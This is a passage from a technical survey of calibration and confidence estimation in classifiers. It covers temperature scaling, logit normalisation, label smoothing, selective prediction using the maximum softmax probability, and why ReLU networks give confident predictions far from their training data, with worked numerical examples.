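| Data and network | Uncorrected | One temperature | Temperature for each input | Bounds | One temperature and bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 21.51 | 2.60 | 1.45 | 8.56 | 2.38 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 7.84 | 1.51 | 1.28 | 5.98 | 1.50 |
| 20 Newsgroups, small text network | 28.95 | 6.23 | 5.83 | 12.04 | 5.75 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 5.60 | 3.77 | 3.56 | 5.60 | 3.75 |

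A single temperature removes most of the calibration error in the first three rows. The vision transformer gains less and, unlike the general pattern of overconfidence, was slightly underconfident to begin with. Using a small extra network to choose a temperature for each input from its logits gives a lower ECE than a single temperature in every row, as expected if inputs differ in difficulty.

A fitted temperature remains correct on new data only if σ²/μ stays the same. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test examples all come from one distribution. Suppose a dirty camera lens halves μ in the two-class example from 2 to 1 and leaves σ at 2. Accuracy falls from 76.0% to 63.8%, and the right temperature rises from 2 to 4. The old temperature gives a mean MSP of 73.5%, almost ten points above the new accuracy. With no correction the mean MSP would be 83.6%, so the old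 temperature still removes about half of the excess. If the new photographs are easier, the same temperature makes the classifier underconfident. Refitting T solves the problem but requires labelled examples from the new source.

### Bounding the probabilities

The bounds in Atarashi and colleagues' table are a minimum and a maximum for every class probability, learned from held-out data. Any probability above the maximum is lowered to it, and the remaining classes share the rest in their original proportions. With a maximum of 0.75, probabilities of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) become (0.75, 0.175, 0.075). This is equivalent to clipping the logits that are too high or too low, with limits that depend on the input.

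A temperature changes the confidence of almost every prediction, whereas a maximum changes only the most confident ones. Atarashi and colleagues prove that, with two classes, suitable bounds reduce the calibration error if the classifier is consistently overconfident at high probabilities and underconfident at low ones. Using the same maximum for every class cannot make an underconfident top prediction more confident, and bounds alone did not improve the vision transformer's calibration. On the other datasets, they helped much less than a temperature did. Adding bounds to a temperature lowered the ECE further, but by at most half a percentage point. Bounds can also give many inputs the same MSP, so those inputs cannot be ranked by MSP.

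The maximum still applies when the data change, so a classifier with a maximum of 0.75 cannot assign 0.99 confidence to a prediction on an unfamiliar input. This limits how overconfident the classifier can be, but it can still be miscalibrated. If accuracy among predictions at the maximum falls to 50%, their confidence is 25 percentage points too high. Atarashi and colleagues used held-out and test examples from the same datasets, so their results do not measure how often this happens.

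### Changing the training loss

Wei and colleagues' logit normalisation (LogitNorm) stops a network from lowering its training loss by stretching its logits. During training, it rescales every logit vector to length 1/τ. This is the same as using a temperature of τ times the vector's original length, which differs from input to input. Doubling all the logits of an example therefore leaves its loss unchanged, and the network can reduce the loss only by changing the relative sizes of the logits.

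At test time, Wei and colleagues computed the ordinary MSP from the raw logits. In their example, one CIFAR-10 image and one unfamiliar image each had an MSP of 1.0 after ordinary training. After training with LogitNorm, the MSP was 0.66 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.14 for the unfamiliar one.

When the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, some unfamiliar images also pass as familiar. Averaged over six outside collections of images, the share that passed fell from 49.5% to 15.7% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 79.8% to 58.5% for one trained on CIFAR-100. With the CIFAR-100 network, the share fell by 54 percentage points on one collection of scenes but by less than one point on another.

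LogitNorm has been tested directly on changed data, but only on whether it helps a classifier reject unfamiliar images. Those results do not show whether confidence would still match accuracy on, say, blurred photographs of the usual classes. Even on familiar images, shortening the logit vector does not necessarily give it the right length. The improvement in calibration that Wei and colleagues report on those images came from combining LogitNorm with temperature scaling.

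Label smoothing changes the target instead. Ordinary training aims at a probability of 1 for the true class, which no finite logits can reach. Label smoothing takes away a small share ε and divides it equally among all K classes, so the target becomes 1 − ε + ε/K for the true class and ε/K for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal these targets, and the true class then leads every other class by

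ln(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε)

With label smoothing of ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 0.91, which requires its logit to lead each of the others by 4.51. With a thousand classes, the target is 0.9001 and the lead is 9.11. Stretching the logits further raises the loss, so training doesn't push them apart without limit, even when the network classifies every training example correctly.

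The engineer chooses the target, which is not an estimate of accuracy. A network that fits its smoothed training labels closely may give a confidence of about 0.91 on test images whether it gets 95% or 70% of them right. If a change of data lowers the accuracy, the method does not lower the target to match. Label smoothing can have other benefits. In results that Agarwala and colleagues cite for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.2%. Training at a temperature of about 3.3 raised it slightly more, to 77.4%. Agarwala and colleagues attribute the effect of training temperature to how the network learns, not to its final confidence.

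Another weakness of label smoothing is that it gives a clear picture and an ambiguous one the same target. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, note that soft labels produced by an algorithm can harm the ranking of uncertain cases. They instead recruited 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit in an image, and turned about six annotations per image into target probabilities.

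Pavlovic and colleagues also trained networks on the annotators' majority choice alone, to separate the effect of soft labels from that of correcting wrong ones. The soft labels improved calibration, measured as closeness to the annotators' distribution of answers, mainly on the difficult images. Computer-generated labels were a poor substitute for the annotators' labels in one set of deliberately ambiguous digits, where the annotators' most common answer differed from the original label on about a third of the images. The experiments used small networks and simple digits. The annotators' labels also record only the ambiguity of the training images, so they cannot supply the right confidence for data from a new source.

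### Neurons that adjust the spread

Some language models have "entropy neurons", which change how sharp the output probabilities are while leaving the ranking of tokens almost unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes them as neurons with large weights but little direct effect on any logit. They act through layer normalisation, which rescales the model's feature vector to a standard size before the last layer turns it into logits.

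As a simplified example, suppose the part of the feature vector that affects the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that the last layer ignores. The total length rises from 3 to 5. Normalisation brings it back to the standard length, which shrinks the useful part to three-fifths of its former size. All the logits shrink by the same factor, as they would at a temperature of 5/3. Logits of (4, 2, 0) become (2.4, 1.2, 0), and the MSP falls from 0.867 to 0.718.

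A real entropy neuron has some direct effect on the logits, so the order of two nearly tied tokens can change. Unlike temperature scaling, it can also shrink the logits by different amounts from one token to the next, because its activity depends on the text.

Du and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons explain why models tuned to follow instructions tend to be more overconfident than their base models. They found largely the same entropy neurons in the base and tuned versions of Llama and Mistral models, and concluded that these neurons do not account for the difference in confidence. The overlap counts against the idea that tuning creates or removes the neurons, but does not by itself rule out that tuning changes how active they are. Because the study compared models with each other, it does not show whether the neurons lower confidence by the right amount on unfamiliar text.

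### Adding a second language model

A November 2026 study shows how far the logits of a tuned language model can overshoot, and how much of the damage simple rescaling repairs. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, trained the language model Qwen2-7B to answer multiple-choice questions, treating the answer letters as classes. They then trained a smaller "sidekick", Qwen2-1.5B, on the same questions, and combined the two sets of logits:

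z_duo = α·z_base + β·z_side

Here β is the weight on the sidekick. Both weights are the same for every question, and the researchers choose them to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out questions. The weights need not add to 1, so they can shrink the logits as well as mix them.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the base model was right 85.3% of the time. Its average confidence was 99.7% when it was right and 98.5% when it was wrong. The correct answer's logit exceeded the highest wrong one by a median of 22.1, which corresponds to odds of about four billion to one. Akturk and colleagues trained the model without weight decay, so nothing in the training objective penalised the growth of the weights.

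The fitted weights were 0.120 for the base model and 0.071 for the sidekick. The combination cut the median margin to 3.8, or odds of about 45 to 1:

| Method, on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.34% | 14.38% | 2.557 |
| Base model with a fitted temperature | 85.34% | 3.54% | 0.525 |
| Both models, each weighted ½ | 85.11% | 12.63% | 1.489 |
| Both models, fitted weights | 85.73% | 2.81% | 0.473 |

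A temperature alone provides 94% of the improvement in ECE and 98% of the improvement in cross-entropy. Its ECE is 0.73 points higher than the fitted pair's, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Averaging the two models' logits without fitting the weights leaves the predictions badly overconfident, so adding a second model does not by itself remove most of the error.

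The sidekick does improve on temperature scaling, however. Akturk and colleagues tested four pairs of models on six sets of questions. The fitted pair had a lower cross-entropy than the temperature-scaled base model in all 24 cases and a lower ECE in 22. On CommonsenseQA, adding the sidekick changed only 2.1% of the answers, and the unchanged answers accounted for 93% of the improvement in cross-entropy over temperature scaling. The sidekick therefore helps mostly by identifying which of the base model's answers deserve less confidence.

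The average cross-entropy rose from 0.003 to 0.121 on questions that the base model had answered correctly, and fell from 17.7 to 2.55 on those it had answered wrongly. Wrong answers were far less common, but the fall was so much larger than the rise that the overall average improved.

Running both models takes about 1.22 times the computation of running the base model alone. BLoB, a more elaborate method that learns a distribution over some of the model's weights, reached a lower ECE of 2.04% on CommonsenseQA but took about eight times as much computation as the pair. Fitting the two weights also needs little data. With a fifth of the held-out questions, the test cross-entropy stayed within 0.011 of its original value on five of the six sets.

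Akturk and colleagues fitted and tested the weights on questions from the same benchmarks, so their performance on other kinds of questions is unknown. The weights are constants, like a fitted temperature, and could become wrong in the same way. But combining two models lets confidence respond to disagreement between them, which a single temperature cannot do. Suppose there are two options and each model favours one by 20 logits. With the CommonsenseQA weights, the combined gap is 3.82 if the models agree and 0.98 if they disagree, so disagreement lowers the MSP from 0.979 to 0.727. Confidence will therefore fall without refitting if unfamiliar questions make the models disagree more often, but it will stay at 0.979 when both make the same mistake by that 20-logit margin.

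## Does the top probability separate right answers from wrong ones?

On inputs like the training data, a classifier's right answers usually have a higher MSP than its wrong ones, and researchers have struggled to find a score that detects mistakes more reliably. MSP separates right answers from wrong ones poorly in some accurate image classifiers, but a simple change in how the score uses the logits fixes most of the problem.

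### When the MSP is the best possible score

Let q(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer to input x is right. A system that abstains on some inputs should answer those with the highest q, because this minimizes its expected error rate for a given coverage, the fraction of inputs it answers. If it accepts an input with q = 0.7 and rejects one with q = 0.9, swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of mistakes by 0.2.

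If the softmax gives the true probability of every class for every input, the MSP equals q(x), so accepting the inputs whose MSP exceeds a threshold is optimal. This result is Chow's rule, and *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) gives it as the reason the MSP is a natural baseline.

The MSP does not have to equal q(x), as long as it puts the inputs in the same order. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, state this weaker condition in terms of a likelihood ratio. Let f_right(x) be the probability density of input x among the inputs that the classifier gets right, and f_wrong(x) its density among those it gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, implies that ranking inputs by f_right/f_wrong lets through the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers rejected. Any increasing function of the ratio gives the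 same ranking. For a classifier with accuracy a, Bayes' rule gives

q/(1 − q) = a/(1 − a) × f_right/f_wrong

so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by q. A score that reported half of q for every input would be badly calibrated but still optimal for choosing what to answer.

Heng and Soh also show when the top-two gap is optimal. The gap equals ln(p_1/p_2), where p_1 and p_2 are the two highest probabilities. If the other classes have negligible probability, p_2 is close to 1 − p_1, so the gap is close to ln(p_1/(1 − p_1)). This value rises with the MSP, so the gap is then as good a score as the MSP.

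The top probability and the gap between the two largest logits can rank inputs differently when other classes hold some of the probability. Suppose one input has true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, and another has 0.5 for the top class and 0.1 for each of five others. The gaps are 0.41 and 1.61, so the second input has the larger gap, although the classifier is right about it only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the first.

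### Why average calibration is not enough

Ordinary calibration only has to hold on average, and Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Answer*, call it weak calibration. They call it strong calibration when the MSP equals q(x) for each input, and prove that the MSP is then optimal. Three equally large groups of inputs show the difference:

| Group | MSP | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
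| A | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

This classifier is perfectly calibrated on average, because groups A and B together are right 80% of the time. If it answers only the third of inputs with the highest MSP, it answers group C and gets 10% wrong. The best choice would be group A, which has no errors. If it answers two thirds by the same rule, it adds a random half of the inputs in groups A and B, and the error rate rises to 15%. Answering groups A and C instead would give an error rate of 5%.

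Tran and colleagues studied models that answer questions about videos with sound. One model, QA-TIGER, answered over 77% of the questions correctly. But when they used its maximum softmax probability (MSP) to decide which questions it should answer, the model could answer only about 14% of them at an error rate of 1%. If the MSP had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the model could have answered at least 77% at that error rate.

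To fix this, they train two small additional networks that use the model's internal features to correct the MSP. A score with a lower squared error does not necessarily rank answers better, though they give this as part of their justification. In the earlier example of ten predictions, the constant score of 0.70 has a mean squared error of 0.210, while the score that ranks all seven right answers above all three wrong ones has a higher error of 0.255.

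### Rescaling can change the order of inputs

Dividing the logits by a temperature T never changes the order of the classes for one input, but with three or more classes it can change which of two inputs has the higher MSP. With two classes, the MSP is logistic(|d|/T), where d is the difference between the two logits, so the input with the larger |d| has the higher MSP at every temperature.

With three classes, it can:

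| Gaps to the top logit | MSP | MSP after doubling the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.909 |

The input in the top row has one close rival class, and the other input has two that are slightly further away. Each rival adds e^(−gap) to the sum in the MSP formula. Doubling the logits squares that term, which shrinks it by a larger factor for more distant rivals. The order of the two inputs by MSP flips when the logits are multiplied by about 1.39, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of about 0.72.

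Temperature controls how much the weaker classes affect the MSP's ranking of inputs. At very low temperatures, the second-largest logit dominates the softmax sum over the classes other than the top one, so the MSP ranks inputs by the gap between the top two logits. At very high temperatures, the MSP is approximately (1 + (M − z̄)/T)/K, where M is the top logit, z̄ is the mean logit, T is the temperature and K is the number of classes, so it ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the mean.

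Temperature scaling can change how the MSP ranks inputs, which some recent work overlooks. Tran and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking and so has no effect on selective prediction. Rabanser lists it among the order-preserving methods, while allowing for rare exceptions. Rabanser and Papernot exclude it from those methods and contrast it with isotonic regression, which applies a non-decreasing function to the MSP itself and so cannot reverse the order of any two inputs.

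Changing the temperature swaps the order of two inputs if their MSPs cross anywhere between the old temperature and the new one. This doesn't require finely tuned logits. With gaps of (1.1, 9) and (1.6, 1.5) instead of those in the table, doubling the logits still reverses the order. Rabanser and Papernot therefore go too far in expecting temperature to reorder only a "vanishingly small" set of inputs. They reason that two inputs have equal MSPs only at isolated temperatures, but a change in temperature can pass through one of those.

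In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, Cacioli (2026) measured the effect of temperature on ten small networks trained on CIFAR-10. The confidence score was the highest probability minus the second-highest, which is similar to the MSP. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.841 at a temperature of 1 to 0.830 at 2, 0.805 at 5 and 0.784 at 30. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks the images, so the temperature must have changed their order.

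### The original tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their 2016 baseline on images, text and speech. They ran classifiers on test examples and measured how well the MSP distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The classifiers ranged from a linear model for film reviews to a large convolutional network for photographs.

| Task | Classes | Error rate | AUROC | Mean MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
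| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |
| Newsgroup topics | 15 | 7.3% | 89% | 53% |
| Reuters news topics | 6 | 2.5% | 89% | 77% |
| Reuters news topics | 40 | 7.6% | 91% | 62% |
| Parts of speech, newspaper text | 45 | 3.7% | 96% | 71% |
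| Parts of speech, tweets | 25 | 12.6% | 89% | 69% |

Every AUROC was well above 50%. On the three image tasks, the AUROC fell as the error rate rose, but this pattern did not hold across the whole table. The six-topic news classifier made few mistakes and the tweet classifier made five times as many, but the news classifier's MSP was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A score with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms when mistakes are rare. A threshold on the MNIST scores that flagged 90% of the 169 mistakes and only 5% of the 9,831 right answers would flag 152 mistakes along with 492 right answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. This area was 48% for MNIST, compared with 1.7% for random flagging, and 62% for CIFAR-100, compared with 21%.

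They also measured how far the whole set of probabilities was from uniform, which gave results very similar to the MSP's. A detector with an extra network trained to reconstruct the input beat the MSP on some tasks but not all.

Based on the last column of the table, they warn that the MSP is misleading when read on its own as confidence. The digit classifier's wrong answers had an average MSP of 86%. This alone does not prove poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated classifier that always reports 90% also reports 90% for its mistakes.

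### Attempts to beat the baseline

Later researchers proposed many replacements for the MSP, but large comparisons found that none was consistently better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared image-classification methods from fields that had previously evaluated them separately. None of the widely used methods outperformed a softmax baseline across a range of realistic causes of failure.

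*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reached a similar result on medical images from several kinds of scanner, ranging from 28×28 to 512×512 pixels. The competing methods included Bayesian uncertainty estimates and scores based on a network's internal features. None won consistently, though a method could win on a single dataset. The result applies only to the methods tested, which did not include every published score.

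Rounding can also make the MSP look worse than it is. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17, so inputs with gaps of 18 and 30 tie. In Akturk and colleagues' language model, where the correct answer had a median lead of 22.1 logits, at least half of the answers would share an MSP of 1. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends converting logits to 64-bit numbers, or applying a temperature, before computing a softmax for ranking. With 64-bit numbers, a two-class MSP rounds to 1 only at a gap of about 37.

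Another approach trains the network with an extra output that signals when to abstain. SelectiveNet is the best-known example. Cattelan and Silva cite a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, who found that networks trained this way did better at selective prediction when engineers ignored the extra output and used the MSP instead.

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, offer an explanation. The additional output learns from the network's losses on its training examples, and late in training the network may classify nearly all of those correctly, leaving few mistakes to learn from. Mishra and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement between the additional output and the MSP, and report better selective prediction than SelectiveNet on three image datasets.

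### Accurate classifiers whose MSP ranks badly

Cattelan and Silva looked for ways to improve the MSP without retraining, using only the logits. They tested 84 ready-made classifiers on ImageNet, choosing any adjustable settings on 5,000 images and measuring performance on another 45,000. They repeated this with ten random splits of the images.

Their measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a highly accurate network, and VGG16, a less accurate one, gave very different results:

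| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature fitted by cross-entropy | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Top-two gap | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalised top logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For a given classifier, the rescaled area depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. A well-chosen temperature more than halves the area for EfficientNet, so temperature must change the ranking. Otherwise, the first three values for EfficientNet would be identical.

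With the raw MSP, EfficientNet's error rate on the images it accepted never fell below 5%, however strict the threshold. When it accepted few images, making the threshold stricter raised the error rate. After Cattelan and Silva changed the score, the same network could classify 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%.

The most effective score on EfficientNet does not use a softmax. It subtracts the mean logit z̄ from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result:

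(M − z̄) / (Σ_k |z_k − z̄|^p)^(1/p)

The value of p is chosen using held-out images, and fewer than 500 were enough for near-best performance. Raising p makes the denominator depend more on the largest logits, so the score mainly compares the top logit with the next largest ones. Unlike Wei and colleagues' logit normalisation, this method is applied after training and leaves the network unchanged.

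Changing the score helped noticeably for 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, including VGG16, nothing that Cattelan and Silva tried was clearly better than the MSP. Across all 84, the average reduction in the rescaled area was 0.069 for the normalised logit, 0.058 for a temperature chosen for ranking, 0.055 for the top-two gap and 0.037 for a temperature fitted by cross-entropy. These averages count a score that does worse than the MSP as zero reduction, because an engineer can check the held-out images and keep the MSP if it works better.

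Cattelan and Silva found that classifiers with very high maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) tended to rank their answers well, and that those with more moderate MSPs had the most to gain. These results ran contrary to their initial suspicion that overconfidence was the problem. They now suspect training methods that use softened targets, such as label smoothing and mixup, but do not settle on a cause.

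One way that underconfidence can harm the ranking is by giving too much probability to very unlikely classes. Suppose there are a thousand classes, and two inputs have these gaps to the top logit:

| Input | Runner-up | Each of the other 998 | MSP | MSP after doubling the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 0.853 | 0.998 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 0.876 | 0.982 |

Input A has a clearer lead over its runner-up than input B does, but its 998 unlikely classes together add 0.123 to the sum in the MSP formula, more than twice the runner-up's 0.050. If those small probabilities are a side effect of training and carry no information about the image, they lower input A's MSP below input B's for no good reason. Doubling the logits makes these probabilities negligible and puts input A above input B.

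The best temperature for calibration may not be the best for ranking right answers above wrong ones. Cattelan and Silva found that fitting the temperature by cross-entropy gave the best calibration but improved ranking only slightly. Normalising the logits before the softmax improved ranking more, but did little for calibration and sometimes harmed it.

After the scores were tuned, a classifier's selective performance depended almost entirely on its accuracy. The improvements also held when the images changed. One ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate on ordinary images and 58.9% accurate on moderately corrupted ones. It could get back to 80.8% on the corrupted images by abstaining on those it was least confident about. Using the MSP to measure confidence, it could still answer 52.3% of them, compared with 58.6% using the normalised logit tuned on clean images.

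### Choosing between the MSP and the top-two gap

The top-two gap needs no temperature tuning, because changing the temperature multiplies every gap by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Heng and Soh compared it with the MSP on three classifiers: EVA, an image network trained on labelled photographs; CLIP, which matches images to written descriptions of the classes; and DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify Amazon reviews. The table uses the same rescaled area as before, so lower values are better.

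| Classifier and data | MSP | Top-two gap | Best combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, ImageNet | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.542 | 0.246 | 0.187 |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.354 |

For CLIP, the MSP column uses a closely related score designed for such models. The gap works much better for both image classifiers and slightly worse for the reviews. It also worked better on every altered version of ImageNet that Heng and Soh tried.

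They attribute the gap's success to its independence from temperature. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a ranking that temperature doesn't change can still be poor, as it was for VGG16. The gap also ignores every class below the top two, which helps when those classes' probabilities are mostly noise and hurts when they contain useful information.

Ignoring the other classes also seems to hurt with Cacioli's networks. At a temperature of 30, their logits are so small that the difference between the top two probabilities is nearly proportional to the gap between the top two logits. That gap alone would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.784, compared with 0.841 for the probability difference at a temperature of 1.

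The best scores in Heng and Soh's comparison also use the network's internal features. Heng and Soh store the features of training examples that the classifier got right and of those it got wrong. A new input scores higher if its features are closer to those of the right examples than to those of the wrong ones, and they add this score to the gap or the MSP. For CLIP, measuring these distances with only 1% of the labelled images still did better than the gap alone.

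### How far real classifiers are from the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier falls short of an ideal selector, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the ideal selector's accuracy at any coverage c above a is a/c.

They trace the shortfall to five sources. Some inputs are ambiguous, and some classifiers are too simple to learn the best possible rule. The confidence score may rank inputs in the wrong order. A finite test set adds random error, and imperfect training or a change in the data can add further error. Only the ranking error comes entirely from the confidence score.

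Ambiguous inputs alone can keep the MSP well short of the ideal selector. Suppose the MSP equals q(x) for every input and its values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Accuracy is then 75%, and no score could do better without more information. The area under the risk–coverage curve is 0.125, compared with 0.034 for the ideal selector and 0.25 for a random one. On Cattelan and Silva's scale, this MSP gets 0.42, almost the same as EfficientNet's 0.440. The evidence that EfficientNet's MSP was faulty is therefore that other scores computed from the same logits did far better, rather than the 0.440 itself.

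Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether better calibration brings classifiers closer to the ideal. The table gives results on CIFAR-100 from Rabanser's thesis, where "excess area" is the area between the real and ideal curves:

| Method | Small network, excess area | Small network, ECE | ResNet-18, excess area | ResNet-18, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| MSP with a fitted temperature | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
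| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

For the small network, a fitted temperature removes 94% of the calibration error but barely changes the excess area. The effect of temperature depends on the classifier, since EfficientNet improved greatly and VGG16 gained nothing. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples as the network learns, reduces the excess area slightly even though its ECE remains high.

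The ensemble has the smallest excess area, but some of its advantage may come from better accuracy. For an error rate of e, a random ordering has an excess area of −(1 − e)·ln(1 − e), which is 0.306 when 40% of answers are wrong and 0.179 when 20% are. A more accurate classifier can therefore have a smaller excess area without ranking its answers any better. Cattelan and Silva divide the excess area by this quantity to make classifiers easier to compare.

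Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its internal features, to see whether those features hold information that the MSP misses. On CIFAR-10, the network improved little on the MSP as training went on. The improvement was much larger on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models, which suggests that the features do hold such information. However, they measured the improvement in squared error, so part of it could come from correcting the level of confidence without getting better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

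## Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier's MSP is usually lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so a low MSP is a partly useful warning sign. But the MSP can be high for an input that belongs to none of the classes. Other scores computed from the same logits sometimes separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better, depending on the network, the number of classes and the kind of unfamiliar input.

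### Why softmax always names a class

Softmax probabilities add to 1 over the K known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". If someone gives a digit classifier a photograph of a coat, the softmax still divides all the probability among the ten digits. The least confident output would be 0.1 for each digit, but ordinary training includes no images with that target.

Even exact class probabilities can be close to 1 for an input unlike the training data. Suppose each input is a single number x, and two equally common classes produce normally distributed values with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first class is logistic(2x), which is 0.999999998 at x = 10. Yet x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, so neither class would plausibly produce it. The probability is still high because the softmax compares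 the classes only with each other, and the first class fits the input far better than the second, though both fit it badly.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in almost every direction for a large family of networks. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with a function (the "rectified linear unit") that replaces negative values with zero. The proof has three steps:

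1. Each unit either outputs zero or passes its value on. While that on–off pattern stays the same, every logit is a linear function of the input, v_k·x + a_k. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, all of them convex.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The scaled input moves along a straight line, which cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Beyond some α, it therefore stays in one region forever.
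3. In that last region, the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j is α(v_top − v_j)·x + (a_top − a_j). If (v_top − v_j)·x is positive for every other class, all the gaps grow in proportion to α and the MSP tends to 1.

For example, if a two-class network has a logit gap of 0.2α + 0.1, its maximum softmax probability is 0.574 at α = 1, 0.891 at α = 10 and 0.99996 at α = 50.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v in any region. If two classes did, the gap between their logits would stop growing. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The condition fails where every unit in a layer outputs zero, because the logits are then constant. The word "almost" allows for the rare directions in which two different classes tie exactly.

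Temperature scaling only delays the effect, since the gaps keep growing even when divided by a fixed T. A radial basis function network can avoid it. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from the training examples, so all the logits approach zero and the MSP approaches 1/K. The theorem does not apply to transformers either. Many of them apply layer normalisation just before the last layer, which limits the size of the logits.

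Ulmer and Cinà prove a related result for changes in a single feature, such as one measurement in a patient's record. As that feature becomes extreme, the network's probabilities approach fixed values, and so do other measures of uncertainty, including those based on ensembles. If three of five networks eventually give class 1 a probability near 1 and the other two give class 2 a probability near 1, the average probability of class 1 stays near 0.6 however much more extreme the measurement becomes.

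### Do the theorems matter for images?

Pixels have a minimum and maximum brightness, so an image can't be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, and they tested how much this matters. They multiplied random-noise images by α until the MSP reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They then clipped the scaled images to the valid brightness range, and the MSP still exceeded 95% for at least 98.7% of them.

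Confident mistakes therefore occur on valid images, but these images are odd, since clipping at α = 8.1 sets about 88% of the pixel values to full brightness. Ordinary photographs gave less extreme results. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean MSP of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The last two values are still far above 0.1, the MSP of a uniform prediction over ten classes.

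Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean MSP on images of house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263. Its mean MSP on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 0.764, so training on noise did not lower its confidence on photographs of similar objects.

### Why the MSP is partly useful

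Softmax confidence can keep rising as an input moves away from the training data, yet the MSP detects unfamiliar images fairly well. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues asked why. They argue that unfamiliar photographs are rarely magnified versions of familiar ones, even though magnifying an input is the obvious way to leave the training data in two-dimensional textbook diagrams. They also identify two tendencies of trained networks that lower the MSP on unfamiliar photographs.

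How well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones depends partly on the arrangement of the classes in the last layer. Each class has a weight vector, and training tends to give these vectors similar lengths and spread them evenly, with a cosine of about −1/(K−1) between any two of the K vectors. Familiar inputs form tight clusters along these directions, which leaves a large region of low confidence between the clusters. Pearce and colleagues tested the effect of the arrangement by freezing the last layer of a small network in various arrangements and training the rest on images of three digits. They also trained a version with the last layer left free. Accuracy was around 99.5% in every case, but only the evenly spread and the freely trained layers gave a high AUROC for telling digits from clothing.

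The other tendency is that deep networks filter out everything except the features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of these features, or has them in unusual combinations. If an input's feature vector has length L and makes an angle θ with the nearest class direction, a simplified formula from the paper gives

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K−1)·e^(−L(1/(K−1) + cos θ)))

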